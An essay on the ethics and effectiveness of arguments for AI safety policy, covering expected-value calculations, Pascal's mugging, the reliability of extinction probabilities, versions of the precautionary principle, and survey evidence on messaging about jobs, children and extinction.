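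In Jones's baseline, the risk over ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. He assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and he gives future generations no weight. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other values stay at the baseline. The listener in the worked example, who would pay up to $33 billion for a measure that removes 1% of the risk, would pay nothing here because Jones assumes that safety is much more expensive.

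The baseline result also seems inconsistent with Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, the source of these results. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but seems to subtract only one year of it from consumption. If the cost is counted over all ten years and nothing else changes, spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is a little over 2%, and 15.8% of GDP is the right answer for a risk of about 10%, which is the advocate's credence in the worked example rather than the listener's.

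So Jones's percentages are weak support for telling a sceptic that his own beliefs commit him to vast spending. They also depend heavily on guesses about how effectively spending reduces the risk, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he "can't tell you exactly" what the right number is. His simpler point, that reducing a 1% risk of death is worth a great deal to the people who face it, still holds if somebody can find a way to do it at a reasonable price. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered.

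Jones assumes that AI will be developed. In an earlier paper, he asked what risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for the economic growth AI might bring, and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. An advocate who asks a legislator to reason by expected value must accept that the legislator may count the lives AI could save as a reason to develop it.

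### Why longtermists make a case that leaves out the long term

Shulman and Thornley write partly for longtermists, and advise them to advocate for policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They think a democracy could accept such a policy, and that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on longtermism, because the most effective measures against risks from AI and pandemics are also cheap ways to save the lives of people alive today.

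Further spending reduces the risk by less and less, because measures overlap. In an invented example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and then a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. A longtermist who asks only for what present people's interests justify therefore gives up fairly little, if Shulman and Thornley are right about which measures those interests justify.

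The main exception is what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. These do little for most people alive today, so Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to argue openly for their moral view, in the hope that citizens will become willing to pay for them. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

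The chapter is plainly a conditional argument. Shulman and Thornley say which premises they are leaving out and why, and disclose that their own estimates of existential risk from AI are close to Ord's 10%. The pseudonymous author of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a forum post that promotes Jones's calculation as one that needs no concern for future generations, is hardly hiding anything either, having signed it "Impatient_Longtermist". ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, so the title claims a shortfall of more than a thousandfold.)

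Someone who presents only the calculation in a private meeting can conceal their motives. Suppose a lobbyist believes that trillions of future lives are at stake, but shows a legislator only the $646 billion figure. She accepts the argument's premises and inference, but he still has a false idea of why she came. How much this harms him depends on what she will ask for next. If she sees the first bill as a step towards measures that he would never accept on his own values, she is treating him much as Gorin's candidate Green treats her voters.

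Shulman and Thornley answer that longtermists should commit themselves, in private as well as in public, to a policy based on cost-benefit analysis and citizens' willingness to pay, and should not push for more once the government has funded everything that passes that test. They argue that longtermists owe this to their fellow citizens, and that people who fear longtermists will go too far would otherwise shut them out. They compare the situation to Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a stranded traveller gets a lift only if the driver believes he will pay on arrival. A legislator loses little by not knowing the motives of a lobbyist who keeps such a promise. But he cannot easily check that she is keeping it, and someone who thinks the whole future is at stake has a strong reason to break it.

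Many AI safety advocates don't need longtermism to justify their concern. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, as Hubinger does, can fear for his own life and his family's. He may back safety measures for exactly the reason Shulman and Thornley give, but with a higher probability of catastrophe. If he argues from the listener's estimate, he could be hiding only his own estimate, not a different reason.

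### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an astronomically large reward. You think he is almost certainly lying. But however small a chance you give him, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that you should hand it over, because a tiny chance of a vast enough gain outweighs any modest certainty. Most people take this as a sign that something is wrong with relying on expected value alone, at least in extreme cases.

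Longtermist arguments are open to this objection because their L can be almost as large as the mugger's promise. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares them to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the stakes are infinite. The version that counts only living people is much less vulnerable to the objection. Its L is large but finite, and a risk of 0.1% over a decade is about the same as an American's risk of dying on the roads, which few people think is too small for governments to address.

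The comparison with road safety is imperfect. A rule that lowers each driver's risk by 1 in 100,000 will almost certainly save some lives. The AI measure in the worked example lowers each person's risk by the same amount but has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of saving nobody. The two have the same expected value. A legislator who would rather save 3,300 lives for sure is not obviously irrational, and neither is a colleague who thinks the death of everyone at once is worse than the same number of expected deaths spread over many years.

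Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith, hold that a rational person may ignore probabilities below some threshold. This would justify refusing the mugger, but it is hard to say where the threshold should lie. It is also unclear whether it should apply to the legislator's 0.5%, to the far smaller chance that the bill makes the difference, or to the even smaller chance that his one vote does. If he ignored chances like the last one, he would have little reason to vote on anything.

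### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to p itself. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from past cases, as car insurers do, or by deduction from a theory. Astronomers use both to estimate asteroid risk, since they have seen thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls with size. AI extinction has neither a comparable set of past events nor a reliable theory, so forecasters are left with personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

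Estimates of the risk vary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was 3%, but a quarter of them answered 0.25% or less and a quarter answered 12% or more. Among people with strong forecasting records, the median was 0.38%, and three-quarters answered 1% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

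A good track record doesn't settle whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. The first is better, but showing this with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule. Someone who regularly estimates one-in-a-million risks at 1% could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that produce these forecasts.

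They have no objection to probabilities as an academic exercise, but they don't think governments should restrict people's freedom based on a number that nobody can justify to the people affected. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that assigning probabilities to such events is useful and can help policy, partly because numerical forecasts make people accountable by letting others see who has been right about AI progress. That is true of progress, but it does not address the point about rare events, because a forecaster can be right about every benchmark and still be very wrong about extinction.

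A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but they do not ask whether those policies would be enough if the risk were high.

The conditional argument partly escapes the objection, because the advocate is not asking the legislator to trust anyone else's number. If he refuses to give his own estimate, she can tell him that the $10 billion measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.03%, and ask whether he is confident that it is lower. Shulman and Thornley similarly note that it is often enough for a risk to exceed "some low value". This approach works well when the threshold is very low and poorly when it is 1.5%, which is in the middle of the range over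 which forecasters disagree. It also does not establish r, and the claim that a measure would remove 1% of the risk is at least as speculative as any p(doom). Someone who rejects all such numbers may still accept a precautionary rule that doesn't use them.

An uncertain listener also has to decide which number to use. Suppose a legislator is 90% sure that the pessimists are wrong, in which case he puts the risk at 0.01%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that they are right and the risk is 10%. He might say he thinks the risk is 0.01%, but his overall credence is about 1%, almost all of it from the chance that the pessimists are right. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that averages like this mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, but he prefers to show the whole range of possibilities. That is helpful,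 particularly for deciding whether to do more research first. But p × r × L uses the average, so the legislator should use 1% when making a single decision by expected value. An advocate can point this out without offering her own estimate.

### Thorstad's criticisms of the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, later published in the journal *Ethics*, that common calculations greatly overstate the value of reducing existential risk. The mistakes he identifies concern cumulative risk, background risk and population.

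The first two are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century. Its chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If people alive now removed all of this century's risk, the chance would rise only to about 13%, because nine dangerous centuries would remain. Someone who treats this century's risk as the whole cumulative risk will think they have secured the distant future, when most of the risk remains. Background risk has a similar effect. If humanity escapes AI but still faces a 20% risk each century from other causes, it can expect to last only a few more centuries, so saving it from AI is worth much less than millions of years of civilisation. As for population, a calculation that assumes the future will hold as many people as possible will overstate the loss if people choose to have small families.

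One longtermist reply is that the present may be an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to almost nothing, so surviving this century would secure most of the future. Another is that the numbers are so large that the argument survives even if they are cut drastically. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate of 10^52 future people, and dividing that by a trillion still leaves 10^40. But this works only if the estimate deserves some credence, and someone who relies on a small chance of an astronomically large future faces the problem of Pascal's mugging again. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that economists already discount the future to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive, and argues that Thorstad's challenge to longtermism ultimately fails.

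The legislator can mostly ignore this dispute. If L covers only people alive now, neither the size of future populations nor what happens in later centuries affects whether a measure is worth its cost this decade. The same is true of the calculations by Shulman and Thornley and by Jones. Thorstad's criticisms matter more to a longtermist advocate. If he is right, she has less reason to want anything beyond what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, and the gap between her demands and the legislator's may shrink.

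### When "even a small chance" is sincere

Some advocates dislike the conditional argument because of how it sounds. A commenter under Soares's post warns that it can set off people's "anti-Pascal's mugging instincts". People regularly hear that they should attend to some unlikely disaster because the consequences would be massive. They don't have time to work out the probabilities, so they learn to ignore all such claims. The commenter reports that sceptics see the argument as a kind of trick, though this is one person's impression of comments on blogs that criticise effective altruism, the movement in which many longtermists are active. Another commenter suspects that these sceptics mainly want to attack the movement and use the argument as a convenient target.

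Soares replies that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is "really small", and that people who retreat to this argument do a lot of damage. Other commenters object that they know of informed sceptics who put it at or below 1%, and the lower quartile of the AI Impacts survey supports them. Soares's claim is better supported for advocates, since few of their published figures could be called small.

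For listeners who think the risk is small, however, this argument may be the only one that could move them this year, and the objection to how it sounds is mostly an objection to what it leaves out. The argument is sincere if the advocate accepts the inference and says that her own estimate of the risk is different. She could tell a legislator: "You think the chance is one in 200, and I think it's nearer one in five. This bill is worth its cost on your figure, but it is nowhere near enough on mine, and I will be asking for more." He may like her less for saying she will ask for more, but he will not feel tricked when she does.

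An advocate who gives her own number is still insincere if she rejects the inference she draws from it. If she thinks it wrong to weigh lives against dollars, she can't sincerely argue that the bill's benefits outweigh its costs, although she can point out that they do by the government's own method. If she thinks only a halt to AI development would help, she can't sincerely claim that $10 billion of research will remove 1% of the risk.

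## Precautionary arguments and the test of consistency

An advocate can appeal to precaution even when a legislator thinks every estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is worthless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up the idea as "better safe than sorry". Precautionary principles call for protective action against a serious harm before anyone has proved it or established how probable it is. The legislator need not accept the advocate's estimate of 20% or defend his own of half a per cent. He only has to agree that the danger is credible and that nobody can rule it out.

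The history of asbestos regulation gives some support to precaution. Regulators disregarded the suspected link to lung disease because nobody had proved it, and by the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. But a legislator who agrees that it is better to be safe than sorry has agreed to little so far, because people use the phrase for at least three different rules.

### Three versions of the principle

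The weakest version of the precautionary argument is that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments adopted this version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. When serious or irreversible damage threatens, they may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to put off cost-effective measures. They can still reject a measure for any other reason, such as that it costs too much or would not work.

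The second version puts the burden of proof on the developer. In 1998 around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread Conference and agreed that whoever proposes a risky activity, and not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means the developer must show safety to some agreed standard before going ahead, whereas previously opponents had to show harm to some standard to stop the activity. Critics often assume the standard is absolute certainty, which nobody could meet. Shifting the burden matters most when evidence is scarce, because the product then stays off the market until the question is settled. It also affects how much evidence there is, because a developer who has to demonstrate safety has a reason to look for problems that they might otherwise prefer not to know about.

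The third version, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad when the probabilities are unknown. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. The second looks wise if you have no idea how likely the shooting is, but you might well take the first if you knew it paid out 99.99999% of the time.

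As a general rule, maximin is far too timid. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 units of some good and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible 15 to make sure of 6 instead of 5. Gardiner therefore borrows three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, adds a fourth, and recommends maximin only when all of them hold:

1. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are.
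2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that caution guarantees.
3. The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Buying insurance is Gardiner's everyday example. The premium is a small loss, and a family whose house burns down without insurance may be ruined.

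The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of broader forms of precaution, defends a narrower version for catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that special precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability. The first two are reasons to correct for bad cost-benefit reasoning, so someone who relies entirely on expected value could accept both, and only the third takes the principle beyond expected value.

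Sunstein later considered AI in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, means knowing what might happen without being able to assign probabilities to it. Sunstein writes that if aggressive measures against AI are justified, one reason is that the risks are potentially catastrophic and nobody can currently assign probabilities to the worst cases. But he sees serious problems with eliminating the worst case if doing so would impose high costs and risks, remove large benefits or possible "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. Opponents of an AI halt say it would do all three. Sunstein offers no general solution and describes his closing paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help".

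### Precaution in arguments about AI

The legal case for precaution about AI relies mainly on the Rio version. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They treat precaution as a general principle of that law, no longer limited to the environment, and combine it with the human right to life. They think AI meets the threshold of "serious or irreversible damage" because many leading experts are worried, and that disagreement among scientists is therefore no reason to wait. They compare today's experts with the small island states, whose representative told negotiators "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when those states called for action on climate change in 1991.

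Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute whether the precautionary principle obliges states to act or merely permits them to. Even if it obliges them, the Rio Declaration's wording covers only cost-effective measures. An advocate would therefore find it hard to defend a halt to AI development on this basis without first estimating what the halt would cost and achieve, a calculation the principle seemed to make unnecessary.

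An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, instead uses maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case. It argues that policymakers should follow this rule when a new technology with uncertain costs and benefits creates a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm", and calls AI a prime example. Gardiner would also ask how much people care about the benefits they would give up.

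The best-known precautionary text on AI is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, organised the statement and published its full text in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

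The first condition uses the burden-of-proof version of the precautionary argument and sets a demanding standard of proof. Development stays illegal while experts disagree, so nobody has to show that superintelligence is dangerous. The standard is far from being met. In the AI Impacts survey, half of the researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% or more. A critic could reply that a field this divided may never reach a consensus, which would make the prohibition permanent in practice. The signatories do not say how broad the consensus must be or who would judge it.

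The second condition concerns consent, so evidence about safety could not satisfy it alone. Wingspread offers some precedent, as its participants wanted precautionary decisions to be "open, informed and democratic", though they did not give the public a veto. One signatory explains in *The perpetual technological cage* that unless superintelligence comes about under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. This objection is about fairness and would hold even if the risks were fairly small. The public seems receptive, at least in polls. thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo.

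The Statement's short introduction says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity" and distinguishes them from superintelligence. This distinction helps satisfy Gardiner's second condition, because if ordinary AI tools can deliver most of the medical and economic benefits, people who forgo superintelligence lose only what it would have added. This reasoning will not reassure anyone who thinks the important cures will require superintelligence.

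### When precaution forbids the precaution

The usual objection to precautionary principles is that they also forbid precautions. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, observes that "risks are on all sides of social situations", so anyone who tries to guard against all of them will find every option forbidden, including doing nothing. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he rejects the strong burden-of-proof version because it "leads in no directions at all". He thinks people miss this because of what he calls "system neglect", in which they focus on one danger and overlook the wider effects that regulating it might have.

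Halting AI development has its own dangers. A rival state might continue and build a more dangerous system, or use its lead to dominate everyone else. Patients might die waiting for drugs that AI would have found. If a disease kills a million people a year and the halt delays its cure by a decade, ten million people die, which is a catastrophe by most definitions.

The best policy under maximin therefore depends on which dangers the legislator considers. The table gives the worst outcome of each of three policies under three views of which dangers count.

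| Policy | Only losing control of the country's own AI counts | A rival's reckless AI counts too | Every conceivable disaster counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| Halt in one country | Delayed cures | Extinction | Extinction |
| Enforced worldwide halt | Delayed cures | Delayed cures | Extinction, for instance from a plague that superintelligence would have stopped |

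Maximin favours either kind of halt in the first column, only the worldwide halt in the second, and no option in the last. The Statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or where, and the table gives the Statement's supporters a good reason to say that they mean a worldwide one. Even then, they have to assume that enforcement works.

Defenders of precaution reply that nobody sensible would use the last column. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the paralysis objection attacks a straw man, because most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the harms of regulating and not regulating are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a requirement of proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing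 the least burdensome of the precautions that meet this test. An advocate of a unilateral halt who takes the danger of a reckless rival seriously would fail the consistency test, and she would fail the efficiency test if safety testing and a reliable way to shut systems down would give the same protection.

Another reply is to consider only realistic threats. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, says all scholars working on it seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. This removes the last column, but somebody has to decide what is realistic, and people disagree about whether extinction from AI is. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems might be sentient, points out a similar difficulty. The principle it discusses needs a probability threshold below which no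 precautions apply, and if we can't say with confidence which side of the threshold an AI system falls on, we can't apply the principle with confidence either. Extinction poses the same problem, so the legislator who was told he could ignore probabilities has to judge whether the probability of extinction is high enough.

The philosopher David Resnik avoids a probability threshold by separating plausibility from probability. He counts a threat as plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, such as precedent, analogy or coherence with what we know, even if we think it will almost certainly never happen. But by the same standard, it is also plausible that a rival will build AI recklessly, or that delaying AI will mean missed cures.

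Sunstein's distinction between pure and bounded uncertainty is probably more useful to the legislator. Suppose he thinks the risk is somewhere between 0.1% and 20% but cannot say more. The $10 billion measure from the earlier example is worth its cost anywhere in that range, so he doesn't need a precautionary principle to justify it. The $500 billion version breaks even at a point inside the range, so a precautionary rule could decide whether he supports it. But the Rio version of the precautionary principle covers only cost-effective measures, and *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* emphasizes that precaution mandates only relatively cheap ones. Precaution therefore helps least with expensive policies, such as a long halt, for which advocates most need an argument.

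### Whether the advocate holds the principle

An advocate who sincerely argues from precaution accepts it as a general rule. One possible test of her sincerity is whether she applies the same principle, with the same standard of evidence, to the downsides of her own policy and to other technologies.

An advocate passes the first part of the test if she considers the ways her own proposal could go wrong and can say why they don't defeat it. The drafters of SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, did this on a small scale. Druzin and colleagues note that the bill required developers to have a way to shut a model down completely in place before training began, and then to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) recommends a similar approach to irreversible harms, which is to buy an "option"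 to prevent them later. An advocate who wants a worldwide halt but has never asked what it would take to enforce one has not applied her own rule to her proposal.

Suppose an advocate supports nuclear power and genetically modified crops but wants AI developers to prove safety before they proceed. She may be sincere, but she should explain why she treats AI differently. She could say that extinction is worse than any reactor accident. She could also say, as Druzin and colleagues do, that with superintelligence "we may have only one shot at getting this right", whereas engineers can learn from a failed reactor. If her only explanation is that she likes nuclear power, she is not motivated by precaution.

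A reviewer in America's *In Harm's Way* (2005) argued that if nuclear risks are catastrophic, Sunstein contradicts himself by promoting both nuclear energy and his principle against catastrophe. This charge seems hasty, because the same principle could favour nuclear power if the alternative is burning more coal, which might change the climate catastrophically. To show a real inconsistency, critics need two cases that are alike in the ways relevant to the rule, and this is often harder than they suppose. There may also be no single rule to apply consistently. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no one decision rule or formula captures what precaution involves. An advocate who agrees can still explain why two similar dangers call for different treatment, but her critics will find it harder to show that she is inconsistent.

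The test is hardest to pass for advocates who think catastrophe is likely but say "we cannot know". Gardiner's first condition for using maximin is that nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities. Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, does not seem to meet that condition, and he would hardly need maximin to want AI development stopped. If he told a senator that we must act because the risk is unknowable, he would be giving a reason chosen to persuade. The senator would not learn how worried he is, and might reasonably take him for an agnostic. Hinton's 10% estimate and his remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk are consistent if he means the number as a rough guess. Druzin and colleagues write that most experts who warn of an existential threat do not claim it is highly probable, only that the risk is unclear and nobody can discount it. This fits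 Hinton fairly well, but not Kokotajlo.

An advocate can check herself by imagining that she became convinced the risk was one in a million. If she would then drop the policy, her support rested on her probability estimate, and she argued from uncertainty only because others would accept it. She could still sincerely use the other two versions of the principle. Someone who puts the risk at 80% can say that lack of proof is no excuse for waiting, or that companies should have to demonstrate safety before they build, since neither claim implies that she has no idea of the probability. An advocate can also use maximin as a conditional argument, by telling the legislator that she thinks the risk is one in five, but that if he believes nobody can know, he should still ask which mistake would be worse.

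### Opponents who demand proof

Opponents of regulation can also fail the test of consistency. When California's legislature debated SB 1047 in 2024, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained of "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would "inevitably" discourage innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The two statements come from different organisations, so neither group contradicts itself. But an opponent who relies on both statements demands proof of the danger while treating the harm from regulation as certain.

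The opponent of regulation may have better evidence than the advocate. Businesses have complied with many regulations and can measure what they cost, whereas nobody has experience of superintelligence. That would justify more confidence in his forecast than in hers, but it hardly supports saying that regulation will "inevitably" cause economic harm. Druzin and colleagues cite research arguing that clear technical requirements can help innovation in high-risk areas. An opponent who passes the test of consistency would say how likely he thinks the economic harm is, how large it might be and what would change his mind.

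Academic critics also sometimes object to speculation inconsistently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". In the same answer, she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. She may be right, but that is also a prediction about a machine nobody has built, so if being speculative is a reason to set aside the claim she rejects, it applies to her own claim too.

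Some opponents also make precautionary arguments without saying so. An opponent who dismisses loss of control as science fiction but warns that a pause would hand China a decisive lead is asking legislators to act on an unproven worst case. If he supports his warning with evidence about Chinese laboratories, he must let the advocate support hers with evidence about how AI systems behave in tests. Their positions may be closer than they sound. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* develops a framework that reconciles the weak forms of precaution and of the innovation principle, which asks regulators to protect innovation. It finds formal support, within limits, for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox would not satisfy someone who thinks the first failure could be irreversible, but she and her opponent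 could at least debate which experiments are safe enough to run in one.

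## Arguing from jobs, children or bioweapons instead

Expected-value and precautionary arguments both require the legislator to think about a catastrophe he doubts. The advocate can instead talk about a harm that already worries the legislator, who may have received letters from parents about chatbots or attended a briefing on engineered viruses. A law that deals with those problems might also make extinction a little less likely. Campaigners have tested which subjects move people most, and some now advise against building a public campaign around extinction.

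### Shared interest, stepping stone or pretext

Suppose a bill would set age limits for companion chatbots, require developers to test new models before release, and let independent auditors check the results. Anna, Ben and Clara all fear extinction, support the bill, and talk to a legislator about teenagers.

Anna has a nephew who became dependent on a chatbot, and she would back the bill even if someone proved that AI could never threaten humanity. She and the legislator have a real shared interest, and she misleads him very little if she never mentions extinction.

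Ben would not have made the trip only to protect teenagers. He wants the auditors because people who learn to inspect chatbots now may be able to inspect far more dangerous systems later. He tells the legislator that he sees the bill as a step toward that, so the legislator can decide whether to support that aim too.

Clara has the same plan as Ben but keeps it to herself. She uses teenagers as a pretext, even if everything she says about them is true.

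Anna and Clara are hard to tell apart until somebody has to compromise. If the industry offers to accept the age limits in return for removing the tests and audits from the bill, Anna may well agree, while Ben and Clara will refuse. The legislator will understand Ben's refusal, but he will be baffled that Clara, his ally on child safety, opposes a child-safety bill.

Many advocates have mixed motives. The same person can care enough about teenagers to sign a petition and enough about auditors to change careers. Motives are especially mixed on bioweapons, because an engineered plague could itself be a catastrophe, and people who fear losing control of AI often fear that too. But the two risks need different remedies. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make a plague less likely but do almost nothing about an AI system that escapes human control. An advocate who mainly fears loss of control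 could get everything she asks for on bioweapons and still consider herself hardly any safer.

### The study that recommends nearer harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for campaigning on nearer harms. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They write openly as advocates, with the stated aim of creating "policy demand" for structural measures that would reduce both catastrophic and everyday risks.

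They give three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death tend to defend their existing view of the world. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI sound unrealistic. And they engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover.

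Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. They also have to explain *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they list among the films that raised public concern. They attribute its effect to the many millions of people in 1983 who had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That seems to fit Europe and Japan better than the American households for which the film was made. Making a danger feel personal also doesn't reliably win support for a policy. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories about their own lives under two unfamiliar risks unrelated to AI. Both risks felt much closer afterwards, but support for action rose substantially on satellite security and only weakly on science funding.

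The other background evidence comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety and the international summit at Bletchley Park later that year. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues call this evidence illustrative, because news events easily distort search data and a search does not predict lasting political activity.

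They then tested messages directly in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They recruited respondents through online panels with demographic quotas and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. The survey used 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

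Jobs was the best-performing theme, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to bioweapons, did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, and existential risk had the lowest average. The abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

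Participants in the focus groups cared a great deal about work, but they rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore score highest in a test of what would make people act, even if its audience doubts that political action is the answer. Messages about children looked more dependable, because all three scored similarly and people across parties are concerned about children.

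### What a forced choice can show

The technique is called maximum-difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Respondents do not rate each message. They choose the best and worst from a small set, again and again, and the researcher works out an overall order from the choices. The simplest score for a message is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

In this test, each person saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3.3 times per person on average and about 3,500 times across the whole sample. If people chose a message as best in 1,050 of those appearances and as worst in 700, it would score (1,050 − 700) ÷ 3,500, or 0.1. A message that people choose as best and worst equally often scores zero.

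MaxDiff has advantages over asking people to rate messages from one to ten. Some respondents give everything a nine, others never go above six, and many will say that every worthy cause is very important. MaxDiff removes those differences by making respondents choose between messages. Trippenbach and colleagues add that this resembles real life, where people have to decide what deserves their limited attention. MaxDiff is a sensible test for a campaign with 18 scripts and money for one advertisement.

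However, the scores don't measure whether any of the messages works. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all 18 messages must average roughly zero, whether all of them work or none do. A large gap between two scores means that people agree about which message is better, but it may be only slightly better. For example, if a thousand people were offered a choice of dollar amounts, they would all pick the largest as best and the smallest as worst, whether the amounts were $100, $99, $98 and $97 or $100, $50, $20 and $1.

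People who choose a message about jobs over one about extinction may be worried about both. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships in the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. They also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. The comparison is rough because the questions were not identical.

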